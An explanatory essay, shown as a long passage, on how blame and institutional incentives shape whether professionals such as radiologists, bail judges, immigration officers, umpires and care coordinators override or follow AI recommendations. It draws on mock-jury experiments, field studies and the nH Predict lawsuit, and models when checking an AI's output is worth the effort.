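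By that standard, jurors who knew that half of the AI's flags were false may have been too lenient. They blamed a radiologist who overrode the AI no more than one who had no AI, even though a 50% chance of a bleed is a strong reason to look again.

Even so, a wrong override does not prove bad judgement. In the earlier example with two random numbers, the overseer who made the best possible use of her information was still wrong in a quarter of her overrides. A jury would hear about some of those errors and none of the cases in which she corrected the AI. Greater blame is easier to justify if she had a poor reason for overriding, or never took a second look. Mock jurors usually have to guess whether either was true, because the short stories they read include few details about it.

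A fair evaluator should also consider how reliable the AI is. Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002) asked actual jurors to consider a hypothetical lawsuit against an auditor. If the auditor's decision aid was highly reliable, jurors held him more responsible for overriding it, and less responsible for following it, than an auditor who had not used one. If the aid was unreliable, it made almost no difference. This is roughly what we would expect from the example with plain and faint bleeds, since the output of an aid that errs often is weak evidence of how hard a case was. But when 226 jurors judged a tax preparer, overriding an aid increased blame and following it reduced blame whether or not the aid was reliable.

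Some of the extra blame may be for defiance itself. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, 633 Americans could spend up to 20 points of their own money to fine people who had either kept 100 points for themselves or kept 60 and given 40 to charity. They spent an average of 5.41 points to fine a selfish person who had received no advice, 4.33 if an AI had advised selfishness, and 6.03 if an AI had advised generosity. The override penalty was therefore 0.62 points, and the cover from following the AI was 1.08. One could defend both, because someone who ignores advice to be generous may be more determined to be selfish.

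But the participants also fined generous people slightly more if they had ignored an AI's selfish advice (2.21 points) than if they had followed its generous advice (1.74). Resisting selfish advice shows, if anything, better character, so the participants seem to have added the extra fine for disobeying the AI.

Undeserved blame could still do some good if it discouraged bad overrides, as it might among the bail judges. But juries would struggle to use blame this way, because they seldom hear about false alarms and cannot tell from a single case whether a radiologist is good at deciding when to override the AI.

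### Reading the scan twice

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment by Bernstein's team, which tested whether jurors punish only the act of overriding the AI. If they did, a radiologist who overrode it could do little to protect herself. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had correctly flagged, after which the patient suffered permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, and found no bleed either time.

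*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint of the study, reports that 106 of 142 participants (75 percent) sided with the patient after the single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53 percent) after the double reading. The 53 percent is nearly the same share as when no AI was involved, as AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes. The 75 percent is close to the 73 percent in the team's first experiment, so the high level of blame for a single-reading override is unlikely to be due to chance.

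Both radiologists saw the AI's flag and rejected it, so overriding the AI cannot explain the 22-point difference between them. Jurors may reasonably have taken the second reading as a sign of care, or thought that a bleed missed in two readings must have been hard to see, or both.

Another possibility is that jurors gave the radiologist credit for forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result. The experiment cannot separate this from the effect of extra effort, because none of the jurors read about a radiologist who looked twice with the flag visible both times. The difference matters to a hospital deciding how to use AI, because any documented second look should help if jurors reward effort, but the radiologist has to record an opinion before the AI's result appears if they reward independence.

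Recording an early opinion could also backfire. A radiologist might report a bleed on her first reading, change the report because the AI found none, and turn out to have been right the first time. The record would then show that she had found the bleed and deferred to the AI. Bernstein's team did not test this case. The closest evidence is Pezzo and Pezzo's finding of leniency towards a doctor who followed an aid against his own opinion. Jurors who saw the correct first reading in writing might be less forgiving.

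### From mock jurors to real verdicts

In most of these experiments, people read a short scenario and answered alone. Real jurors deliberate, which could temper or strengthen their first reactions. They also hear from expert witnesses. Tobia and colleagues note that each side would normally bring one, so jurors would hear arguments for and against accepting the AI's advice. An expert could explain why a careful radiologist might have dismissed the flag. In the filmed trial, which gave jurors more information than a short scenario, defying the aid had no clear effect on verdicts.

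The participants may also differ from jurors. Tacconelli and colleagues dropped nearly half of their American participants for not finishing or for failing attention checks, but a court cannot remove jurors for misremembering a detail. Tobia and colleagues dropped about a third, though their results held with everyone included.

Most malpractice claims settle before they reach a jury. Mock verdicts are still relevant, as Tobia and colleagues argue, because lawyers decide what to offer or accept by estimating what a jury would do. But an insurer that overestimates how harsh juries are might pay more to settle a case over a dismissed AI flag than these experiments would justify.

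A doctor's legal risk also depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed. Tobia and colleagues describe a doctor who is extremely confident that the AI's standard advice will hurt the patient. Following it would make her easier to defend in court, but overriding it would make a lawsuit much less likely. The gap should therefore matter mainly in close cases, as it does in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

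Their model can also be used to estimate how much the measured gap could distort decisions. Suppose a radiologist cared only about losing in court, and the percentages for the missed bleed, without error rates, were her real chances of losing. Her expected penalty for missing a bleed would be about 30 percent higher than usual if the AI had flagged it, and 11 percent lower if the AI had missed it too. Her threshold for reporting a bleed would then fall from 10 percent to about 8 percent on flagged scans and rise to about 11 percent on the rest.

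A wrong override would bring the radiologist about one and a half times the loss of an equally harmful error made by following the AI. A ratio of that size raises the final error rate from 12.5 percent to 12.9 percent in the example with two random numbers. The ratio would be higher if juries also awarded more money against doctors who defied an AI, as the harsher punishments in the filmed trial suggest they might, and lower if the radiologist also cared about losses that do not depend on the AI, such as guilt over the patient's injury. She would have to believe the gap was considerably larger than it was among Bernstein's jurors for it to distort her decisions much more than this.

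## Do professionals change their decisions to avoid blame?

Blame can affect a patient or defendant only if the professional expects it and decides differently because of it. This is hard to test because a recommendation usually arrives together with new information. If judges become more lenient after a court adopts a risk tool, they may have learned that many defendants are less dangerous than they had thought. Or they may expect less blame if something goes wrong, because they can point to the tool. In Kentucky, judges had the information before they had the recommendation, so researchers can tell these explanations apart.

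### A recommendation added to an existing score

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied Kentucky bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court official phoned a judge, described the case and could mention the defendant's risk level for missing court or being rearrested. The level came from a checklist that gave points for factors such as past convictions and missed court dates. A score of 0 to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The judge heard the level but not the score, and decided within a few minutes whether the defendant had to post money to be released.

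In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how officials calculated the scores. Judges who disagreed only had to give a reason, and saying "flight risk" over the phone was enough. The legislature was asking for a large change, since 90 percent of defendants were at low or moderate risk but judges had been releasing only 32 percent without money bail. The recommendation would have had to cover only scores below 4, instead of below 14, to match what judges were already doing.

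Albright sets out two theories of how judges might respond. In her model, a judge weighs the reputational cost of releasing someone who then offends against the cost of keeping someone in jail. She requires money bail when

P(misconduct if released) × cost of misconduct > P(jail if bail is set) × cost of jailing

If a recommendation only conveys information about risk, the new law should not have changed judges' decisions, because they already knew the risk levels. But if a recommendation also reduces the blame for releasing someone who offends, judges should have become more lenient towards low- and moderate-risk defendants and treated high-risk defendants as before.

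For example, suppose half of the defendants who get money bail cannot pay it, and a judge minds a new offence four times as much as jailing someone. She will release a defendant without bail if the chance of a new offence is at most 12.5 percent. If the recommendation takes away a third of the blame for a new offence, her limit rises to about 19 percent, even though she has learned nothing new about the defendant.

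Albright tested these predictions on about 131,000 first bail decisions. Under the same law, police had to issue citations instead of making arrests for some minor offences, so she excluded those offences to keep the mix of defendants the same.

She first compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, before and after the law. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 percent, among low- and moderate-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended it, relative to the high-risk group. The increase occurred at every risk score from 0 to 13. Judges still set money bail in roughly half of the cases in which the law advised against it, so they did not treat the recommendation as an order.

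She then compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. Someone with a score of 13 is barely less risky than someone with a score of 14, but only the person with a 13 got the recommendation. After the law, defendants just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without bail than those just above it. Some of this gap was due to the label "moderate," and some to past felony convictions, which were more common just above the line. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. The remaining 6.2 points are an increase of about 40 percent over the rate for defendants with a score of 14, of whom 16 percent were released without bail.

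The law also required officials to tell judges the risk level, which had previously been optional, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time, which could explain part of the effect. Albright estimated how often judges had already been using the levels by looking at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Crossing that line made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. These figures imply that judges were already using the levels in about 80 percent of cases, assuming that judges who had not used them would have responded like those who had. Allowing for the other 20 percent lowers the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which is still an increase of 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

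The 80 percent is a rough estimate, because the difference between the two jumps could be due to chance. But Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges hardly need a checklist to see that these defendants are low-risk, yet the share released without bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

### Cover from the legislature

The Kentucky recommendation probably gave judges cover against blame for releasing people. A judge who overrides advice to release someone seldom makes a visible error, so she is unlikely to face an override penalty. If she releases someone who goes on to offend, the error is very visible, but the law gave her a way to explain it. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature." She also cites a report that after New York changed its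 bail law, judges there routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

However, Albright observed what judges decided, but not why. Her evidence counts against the theory that recommendations matter only as information about risk, but reduced blame is just one of several other possible explanations. Some judges may have thought that the legislature should set bail policy and that they ought to respect it. Others may have found it easier to agree with the recommendation than to give even a short reason for disagreeing.

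Judges may also have learned something about risk from the recommendation. The label "moderate" ranks a defendant above "low" but does not state the probability of misconduct, so a judge could have inferred from the law that moderate-risk defendants were safer than she had assumed. This could explain part of the change near the high-risk line, but it would not explain the change for people with no risk factors.

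The survey experiment described earlier raises another problem for the blame theory. Americans in that experiment did not blame a judge less for a lenient decision when an algorithm had recommended it. If Kentucky voters felt the same way, judges were relying on protection from blame that they did not have. But the experiment was about software, and the Kentucky recommendation was in a state law. Judges may reasonably have expected that citing the legislature would protect them better than citing a checklist. A doctor who uses a hospital's AI may have no similar authority to cite.

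The study also does not show that cover from blame made decisions worse. When only wrongful releases are visible, judges have a reason to jail too many people, and cover for releasing them counteracts that. McLaughlin and Spiess allowed for this possibility in their model, and Albright suggests that recommendations may bring a decision-maker's incentives closer to society's goals. A legislature that wanted more people in jail could use the same mechanism.

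### Judges before an election

Blame for overriding a recommendation to detain is easier to imagine. Albright cites a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. Critics complained that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. If judges fear this kind of attack, they should be most reluctant to override a recommendation to detain just before an election.

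Angelova and colleagues found that pattern among judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, the judges became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. If the judges had come to trust the algorithm, they would have had no reason to stop following it after the election.

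This comes closer to testing motive than the Kentucky study does, because public scrutiny changed while the algorithm stayed the same. But elections also give judges a reason to look tough on crime, with or without an algorithm. A judge who wanted to detain more people would naturally start with those at high risk, whom the algorithm recommends detaining. The result is therefore stronger evidence that judges respond to the threat of blame than that they fear blame for contradicting an algorithm.

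Misconduct hardly changed, perhaps because most of the additional people jailed would not have committed any if released, or because there were too few of them to affect the overall rate. Angelova and colleagues conclude that public scrutiny, at least from elections like these, will not make judges use algorithms more effectively.

### Immigration officers and their supervisors

Most people who work with recommendations have less independence than judges. Officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), for example, decide whether to detain people facing deportation, and they answer to supervisors. In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) studied what these officers did when their software stopped recommending release.

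Before 5 June 2017, ICE's tool could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. On that day, the agency removed the release option and made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. From then on, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. The share of people released, with or without a bond, fell from around 10 percent to around 5 percent. Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, although the tool was making many more of them.

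Before the change, the officers had overridden recommendations to release well over half the time but almost never overrode recommendations to detain, so they were not simply following the computer's recommendations. People who follow a tool to save effort, or because its suggestion sticks in their minds, should follow both kinds of recommendation. These officers followed it when it recommended detention, which was safer for them because needless detentions seldom come to light.

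The officers may also have preferred detention for reasons unrelated to blame. *The Human Factor* (2021) measures their punitive bias as the difference between how often they disagreed with low risk scores and how often they disagreed with high ones. It also provides evidence that politics affected how often they disagreed. The politics of immigration had changed by June 2017, a few months into a new administration, but a gradual change in attitudes would not explain a sudden fall in releases on the day the software changed.

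After the change, supervisors also became more likely to reverse an officer who had ordered release against the tool's advice. An officer who expected this had even less reason to override, since doing so might only show his boss that he disagreed. Hausman suggests that officers may have been almost entirely unwilling to override in favour of release because they lacked independence. He could not separate the effect of the new recommendations from that of changes to the tool's flight-risk scores, so some officers may have been responding to what looked like new information.

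The software update let ICE halve releases without announcing a new policy, although officers still formally made each decision. Protection from blame may also have helped reduce releases, because an officer who detained someone could truthfully say that the tool had recommended it.

### Umpires whose mistakes appear on a screen

Professional tennis lets researchers observe how experts behave when a machine can publicly prove them wrong. In 2006, tournaments began letting players challenge line calls. After a challenge, the stadium screen showed where the ball had landed according to Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 millimetres, and this result replaced the umpire's call. *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares calls before and after this change, using 698 men's singles matches. Hawk-Eye had already been recording matches for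 television, so the researchers could count the umpires' mistakes in both periods.

The change in which mistakes the umpires made was clearer than the change in how many they made. On balls landing within 20 millimetres of the line, they went from calling 42.8 percent in to calling 49 percent in. Errors on balls that had landed just out rose by 8.5 points, or about a third, while errors on balls that had landed just in became less common. For all balls within 100 millimetres of the line, the error rate fell by about 1.1 points from 13.9 percent, a drop small enough to be due to chance once the researchers accounted for differences between points and matches.

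Hawk-Eye review made a wrong "out" call the more embarrassing mistake for tennis umpires. If an umpire calls a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the challenger wins the point and the match goes on. If he calls it out and it was in, he has stopped a rally that can't be resumed. He then has to decide whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and his decision often infuriates one of the players. Almog and colleagues estimate that the prospect of being overruled made umpires care 37 percent more about wrongly calling a ball out.

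The umpires probably didn't change their calls out of fear for their careers, because the tour did not use Hawk-Eye to assess them during these years. But an umpire who cared only about fairness might have made the same change. Before challenges existed, neither kind of mistake could be corrected. Afterwards, a player could fully reverse a wrong "in" call but not always a wrong "out" call, because the call had stopped the rally, so it made sense to call doubtful balls in and let the players challenge. Almog and colleagues count the umpire's frustration at being unable to restore the rally as part of the psychological burden of being overruled, so their 37 percent figure includes more than embarrassment.

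The umpires also had no recommendation to follow. They called the ball first and the machine corrected them later, so the study cannot measure a penalty gap. It does rule out some of the usual rival explanations, because an umpire cannot be influenced by a suggestion he has not seen or save effort by agreeing with it. Experienced professionals still moved their threshold when one error came to have worse consequences than the other, although the full shift took more than a year.

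### Rules that make overriding costly

A hospital or insurer can make overrides unpleasant through its own rules, often without mentioning blame, even if no jury has punished one.

The mildest rule is to ask people for a reason when they override a recommendation. Kentucky judges could give one in a few words, and they continued to override about half the time. Requiring a longer form may have more effect. Hausman cites work by Mummolo on New York police, who made fewer street stops after a change in procedure required extra paperwork for them. A larger share of their searches then turned up contraband. The officers seem to have given up the stops they had least reason to make, which is how McLaughlin and Spiess expect a small burden on every override to work. A police department might welcome that result, but a few of the abandoned stops would presumably have turned up contraband.

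Needing someone else's approval is a bigger obstacle. In 2023, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a cancer nurse in California whose hospital's software had warned that her patient might have sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong, because the patient's leukaemia could explain the blood count that triggered it. By her account, she needed a doctor's approval to override it and could face discipline if she overrode it and was mistaken. She drew the patient's blood for testing instead, and the alert turned out to be wrong.

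This is one nurse's account of one shift, and the hospital's rule may be reasonable. Sepsis kills quickly, a blood test is a small burden, and a nurse who is sure may still be mistaken. But following the alert had little downside for her, because the patient bore the needle and the risk of infection. If she had overridden it, she would have had to call the doctor and face any discipline. Requiring approval adds effort, but it may also remove some of a nurse's fear, because a doctor who agrees to the override shares responsibility for it. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County resisted some false alarms despite a similar rule.

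An institution can also create a penalty gap by reviewing one kind of decision more often than the other, even if it punishes all the errors it finds equally. Suppose such a hospital reviews every override but only one in ten of the decisions that follow the AI, and errors come to light in no other way. A radiologist is then ten times as likely to be punished for a wrong override as for wrongly following the AI. In the earlier example with two random numbers, a tenfold difference raises the error rate from 12.5 to 20.9 percent and cuts overrides from 25 to 4.5 percent of cases.

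Targets for agreement with a tool go further, because they penalize people for correct overrides as well as wrong ones. The best-known allegation of this kind concerns naviHealth, which manages patients' care after they leave hospital and is owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group. Its nH Predict tool forecasts how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home. In November 2023, the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the tool's forecast, and that those who missed the target risked losing their jobs.

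For a forecast of 20 days, 1 percent is about five hours. Such a target would leave a care coordinator almost no room for judgement if it applied to each patient, and if it applied to an average across patients, she could keep one patient longer only if another left early. The threat of dismissal could easily be enough to make a coordinator follow the tool even when she was certain it was wrong.

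Whether this happened is still disputed. Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that it had used nH Predict to deny care that the patients' insurance should have covered. A spokesperson for Optum, the part of UnitedHealth that includes naviHealth, denied that the tool decides coverage and described it as a guide for planning care, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker’s. The judge dismissed several claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

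The dispute now covers staff incentives. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over records of performance evaluations, pay and discipline for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this kind of care. The records must go back to November 2017, before the company began using the tool, so that the families can see what changed. The magistrate judge refused to order the release of disciplinary records for all naviHealth employees.

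She ruled only that the records are relevant, not that UnitedHealth punished anyone for disagreeing with nH Predict, and she deferred the question of whether the tool decides coverage. She cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. But that rise could have come from the tool's forecasts, pressure on staff to follow them or a general decision to approve less care.

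The families want to represent other UnitedHealth members in a class action. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask the court for permission and set the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) shows that in August 2026 the two sides were still disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a defence after the deadline. Social media posts were then presenting the case as breaking news about an AI with a 90 percent error rate, though the lawsuit was nearly three years old, as Potter (2026) pointed out in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*. The 90 percent figure is the plaintiffs' claim about the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Even if it were correct, it would be a poor estimate of the tool's error rate because people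 with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

If the allegations are true, the case also differs from the others in who benefited from the penalty, because an insurer saves money when patients leave early. McLaughlin and Spiess measure harm by what the institution loses, but such a target could benefit the institution while harming patients who needed more time and whose coordinators knew it.

### Following with nothing to fear

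People may also follow a recommendation when they wouldn't be blamed for overriding it. If this is common, some of the behaviour that looks like blame avoidance may have a simpler cause.

In four studies reported in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) gave 1,445 online workers image-classification tasks that they could do perfectly without help. A substantial share of the workers still accepted wrong answers from an AI. The reason seems to have been partly social, since people who felt more uncomfortable about disagreeing with the AI were more likely to give in to it. People in older conformity experiments similarly gave obviously wrong answers to match a group.

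That discomfort resembles a fear of blame, and the two may be hard to separate in people whose pay depends on a stranger accepting their work. But the workers conformed less when they thought their decisions would have large real-life effects. Fear of blame would normally make them conform more in that case, since people are blamed more for mistakes that hurt someone. Perhaps the workers went along with the AI because they saw little reason to argue, and took their own judgement more seriously when the decision mattered. If so, doctors and judges should conform less in this way, because their decisions always matter to someone.

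Teachers seem to be a better comparison, since grading is part of their job. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. Each teacher saw which of the five answers were right, so the correct mark was easy to work out. The correct mark was 8 for some teachers, which made the suggested mark too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that the suggested mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI.

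| | Mark suggested by a colleague | Mark suggested by an AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggested mark too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points from the correct mark | 1.6 points |
| Suggested mark too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

After adjustment for other differences between the teachers, the AI label left harsh marks 0.3 points (22 percent) further from the correct mark. It made no clear difference to lenient marks. The teachers faced no penalty for changing either kind of mark, so some of them must have deferred to the AI for other reasons.

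Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark still ended up 1.4 points from the right answer on average, although they could have found it by counting. The mark of 5 seems to have acted as an anchor whoever had supplied it, and this effect was much larger than the extra effect of the AI label. An institution that blamed all such errors on deference to AI, or on fear, would be wrong about most of them.

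Goulas and colleagues think that teachers left the AI's harsh marks in place because they saw it as competent and responsible for its decisions. The second reason sounds like blame avoidance, since a teacher may feel less need to correct a mark that someone else has to answer for. However, the teachers answered questions about the grader after choosing their marks, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. The researchers also attribute most of the effect to a belief that the AI was more able than a human grader, which is puzzling because they report that teachers rated the AI as less able in both scenarios.

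Anchoring and discomfort could explain part of the Kentucky result. A judge who hears "release without bail" may start from that position and feel awkward about rejecting it on the phone. These explanations fit the other cases less well. Anchoring does not get stronger before an election and weaker after it. It should also have made ICE officers follow advice to release people as well as advice to detain them, and the umpires had nothing to anchor on. In each of these cases, the professionals moved towards the choice that would expose them to less criticism.

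But most of these professionals had a good reason to fear one kind of error whether or not a machine was involved. Judges fear releasing someone who then commits a crime, and immigration officers probably do too. A more direct test would be to randomly assign doctors or judges different penalties for wrong overrides while leaving the blame for other errors unchanged. David Almog's experiment with freelancers came close by varying whether an evaluator could see their reliance on the AI, but the freelancers were sorting blurred pictures and faced no risk of being sued for a mistake.

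## Does blame reduce the effort put into checking the AI?

A Kentucky judge had heard the facts of the case by the time she heard the recommendation. A radiologist has to examine the scan to find the facts, and she can choose how carefully she looks. McLaughlin and Spiess leave this choice out of their model. If blame makes a careful look pointless, the radiologist may never acquire any private information.

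### When a check is worth the trouble

Suppose an AI has read a scan, and the radiologist can either sign off on its result or examine the scan closely first. If she skips the check, she follows the AI. If she checks, she overrides the AI whenever her own reading contradicts it. A check saves her from blame when it catches an AI error, but exposes her to blame when it leads her to reject correct advice. She should check only if

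(AI error rate × chance that a check catches the error × blame for following into an error)

− (rate of correct AI advice × chance of a false alarm × blame for a wrong override)

> cost of checking

A false alarm here means she thinks the AI is wrong when it is right. The loss is her time and attention, measured on the same scale as blame.

Suppose the AI errs on 10 percent of scans. A check catches 80 percent of its errors and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the scans it got right. Following a wrong answer and overriding a right one each bring 10 units of blame, and the effort of a check is equivalent to 0.2 units. Per scan, checking avoids 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8 units of blame by catching errors and adds 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 through wrong overrides. The net reduction of 0.35 exceeds the 0.2 units of effort, so checking is worthwhile. It also helps patients by reducing errors from 10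 per 100 scans to 6.5.

If the blame for following the AI when it is wrong is halved and nothing else changes, catching errors is worth only 0.4, the difference becomes −0.05, and the radiologist stops checking. Each error harms patients as much as before, but they now suffer 10 errors per 100 scans.

Checking would not change her decision, even if it took no effort. When her reading contradicts the AI, the AI is wrong 64 percent of the time. Overriding it would bring expected blame of 3.6 (a 36 percent chance of 10), and following it would bring 3.2 (a 64 percent chance of 5), so she would still follow it.

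| | Gain from catching AI errors | Loss from wrong overrides | Difference | Does she check at a cost of 0.2? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal blame, AI errs on 10% | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Blame for following halved | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.05 | No |
| Blame in the mock jurors' proportions | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.13 | No |
| Equal blame, AI errs on 5% | 0.40 | 0.475 | −0.075 | No |

The third row scales blame by how often mock jurors who heard no error rates sided with the patient in the missed brain bleed case. Blame of 10 becomes about 8.9 for following and 12.9 for overriding. In the earlier example with two random numbers, a gap of this size barely changed the error rate. Here it raises the rate from 6.5 to 10 percent, because the radiologist who stops checking gives up the good overrides along with the doubtful ones. This result depends on the effort of a check being close to its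 benefit. If the effort were 0.1, she would keep checking.

Cover and an override penalty of the same size also affect checking differently. In the example, the radiologist stops checking when cover reaches about 1.9, or when the override penalty reaches about 3.3. Her checks catch eight AI errors per 100 scans and produce only 4.5 wrong overrides, so the blame for following affects her decision more. If the AI erred on 5 percent of scans, wrong overrides would slightly outnumber caught errors, and the override penalty would matter more.

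### Why a better AI gets less scrutiny

The last row of the table has no penalty gap. The radiologist stops checking because the AI is more accurate, which leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct advice to reject by mistake. With equal blame, checking is no longer worth the radiologist's effort once the AI errs on fewer than about 8.2 percent of scans. Reducing the AI's error rate from 10 to 8 percent therefore raises the final error rate from 6.5 to 8 percent.

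That is not necessarily bad. If blame matches the harm to patients, the combined loss from errors and checking falls from 0.85 per scan with the weaker AI to 0.80 with the better one, so she is right to spend her time on something else. It becomes a problem when the harm to a patient is much greater than the blame she receives for an error. If the AI's error rate were below about 5.9 percent, more than half of her alarms would be false, and she would need a more accurate way of checking before it made sense to act on them.

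As an AI's errors become rarer, an employer has to pay more to keep people vigilant, and may rationally prefer a less reliable AI or no human review, according to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove more generally, in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final answers, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

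In an example from Yin and colleagues, a worker needs a reward of 5 per correct answer to catch half of the AI's errors when the AI errs 10 percent of the time, and 50 when it errs 1 percent of the time. They suggest planting known errors among the AI's answers and paying a bonus for catching them, so that the reward for checking depends on how many errors the employer plants. False alarms, which their model leaves out, would make the problem worse.

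People may also get worse at finding errors as errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets. In the example with equal blame, an AI that errs on 9 percent of scans is worth checking if checks catch 80 percent of its errors, but not if they catch 70 percent.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people check an AI less when it is more accurate. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out the applicants with strong mathematical skills. He could check their answers against the applicants' test scores. Each recruiter had a perfect AI, one that was right about 85 percent of the time, one that was right about 75 percent of the time, or no AI. He told those with an AI how accurate it was, and he paid recruiters a bonus of up to $20 for accurate answers.

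Recruiters with no AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Compared with them, recruiters with the 75 percent AI spent about ten seconds longer, and those with the 85 percent AI spent about a second less, a difference that could easily be chance. There is therefore clearer evidence that the 75 percent AI increased recruiters' effort than that the 85 percent AI reduced it.

The paper is better known for finding that people did worse with the better AI, but the evidence for this is weaker. The recruiters made the right choice about 75 percent of the time with either AI, and the small difference between the groups could be chance. The group with the weaker AI had a clearer lead only on a score that also counted how confident recruiters were. Both groups were well below the 85 percent that the better AI would have scored alone. The recruiters who had that AI would have done best by checking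 less and following it every time.

### A bonus for independent answers

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can accept the AI's answer or solve the task herself. She earns a reward for a correct answer and pays a penalty for a wrong one, whichever way she got it, but solving also costs effort. If she wants the highest expected payoff, she accepts the AI's answer when

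AI's chance of being right ≥ her chance of being right − effort / (reward + penalty)

For example, suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and solving takes effort worth 1 penny. Someone who would be right 80 percent of the time should accept answers from any AI that is right at least 63 percent of the time. She would therefore follow some AIs that are less accurate than she is, even though she knows exactly how accurate both are and faces no penalty gap. An extra penalty for being wrong on her own would make her follow even less accurate ones.

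Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for correct answers that people work out themselves. A bonus equal to the effort divided by the person's chance of being right (1.25 pence here) exactly offsets the effort, so she accepts the AI's answer only when it is at least as likely to be right as her own.

In a test of this idea, 180 online workers had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose to accept the answer or classify the image themselves. One group earned a flat rate. The second could also earn a bonus on every image, and the third could earn a larger bonus only on images where the AI had low confidence. The maximum pay was £1.80 in every group.

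| | Flat rate | Bonus on every image | Bonus only when the AI had low confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for solving it correctly | – | 3p | 6p |
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
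| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people far less willing to accept the AI's answer outright. Workers in the last group accepted it on 10 percent of the images with a bonus and 45 percent of those without one, so they seem to have put more effort into the images that paid extra. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because Holstein and colleagues gave more weight to workers whose behaviour varied less.

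The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report statistically significant differences, but overall these are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, too small for a simple comparison of groups of 60 to distinguish from chance. Even the seven-point gain on images where people tend to beat the AI is only a quarter of a standard deviation.

Some workers also said they chose to solve images when they already agreed with the AI, just to collect the bonus offered on every image. Other answers that matched the AI's must have been honest agreement, since people who solve more of the easy images will match a correct AI more often. But an employer who saw only that acceptance had fallen from 50 to 13 percent would overestimate how much independent thinking the bonus had produced.

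### What people have to answer for

Psychologists began studying accountability and automated advice in the 1990s, after finding that people often failed to look at reliable information in front of them. Skitka's *Automation* describes a flight simulation in which 80 students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that told them when to respond, and they knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

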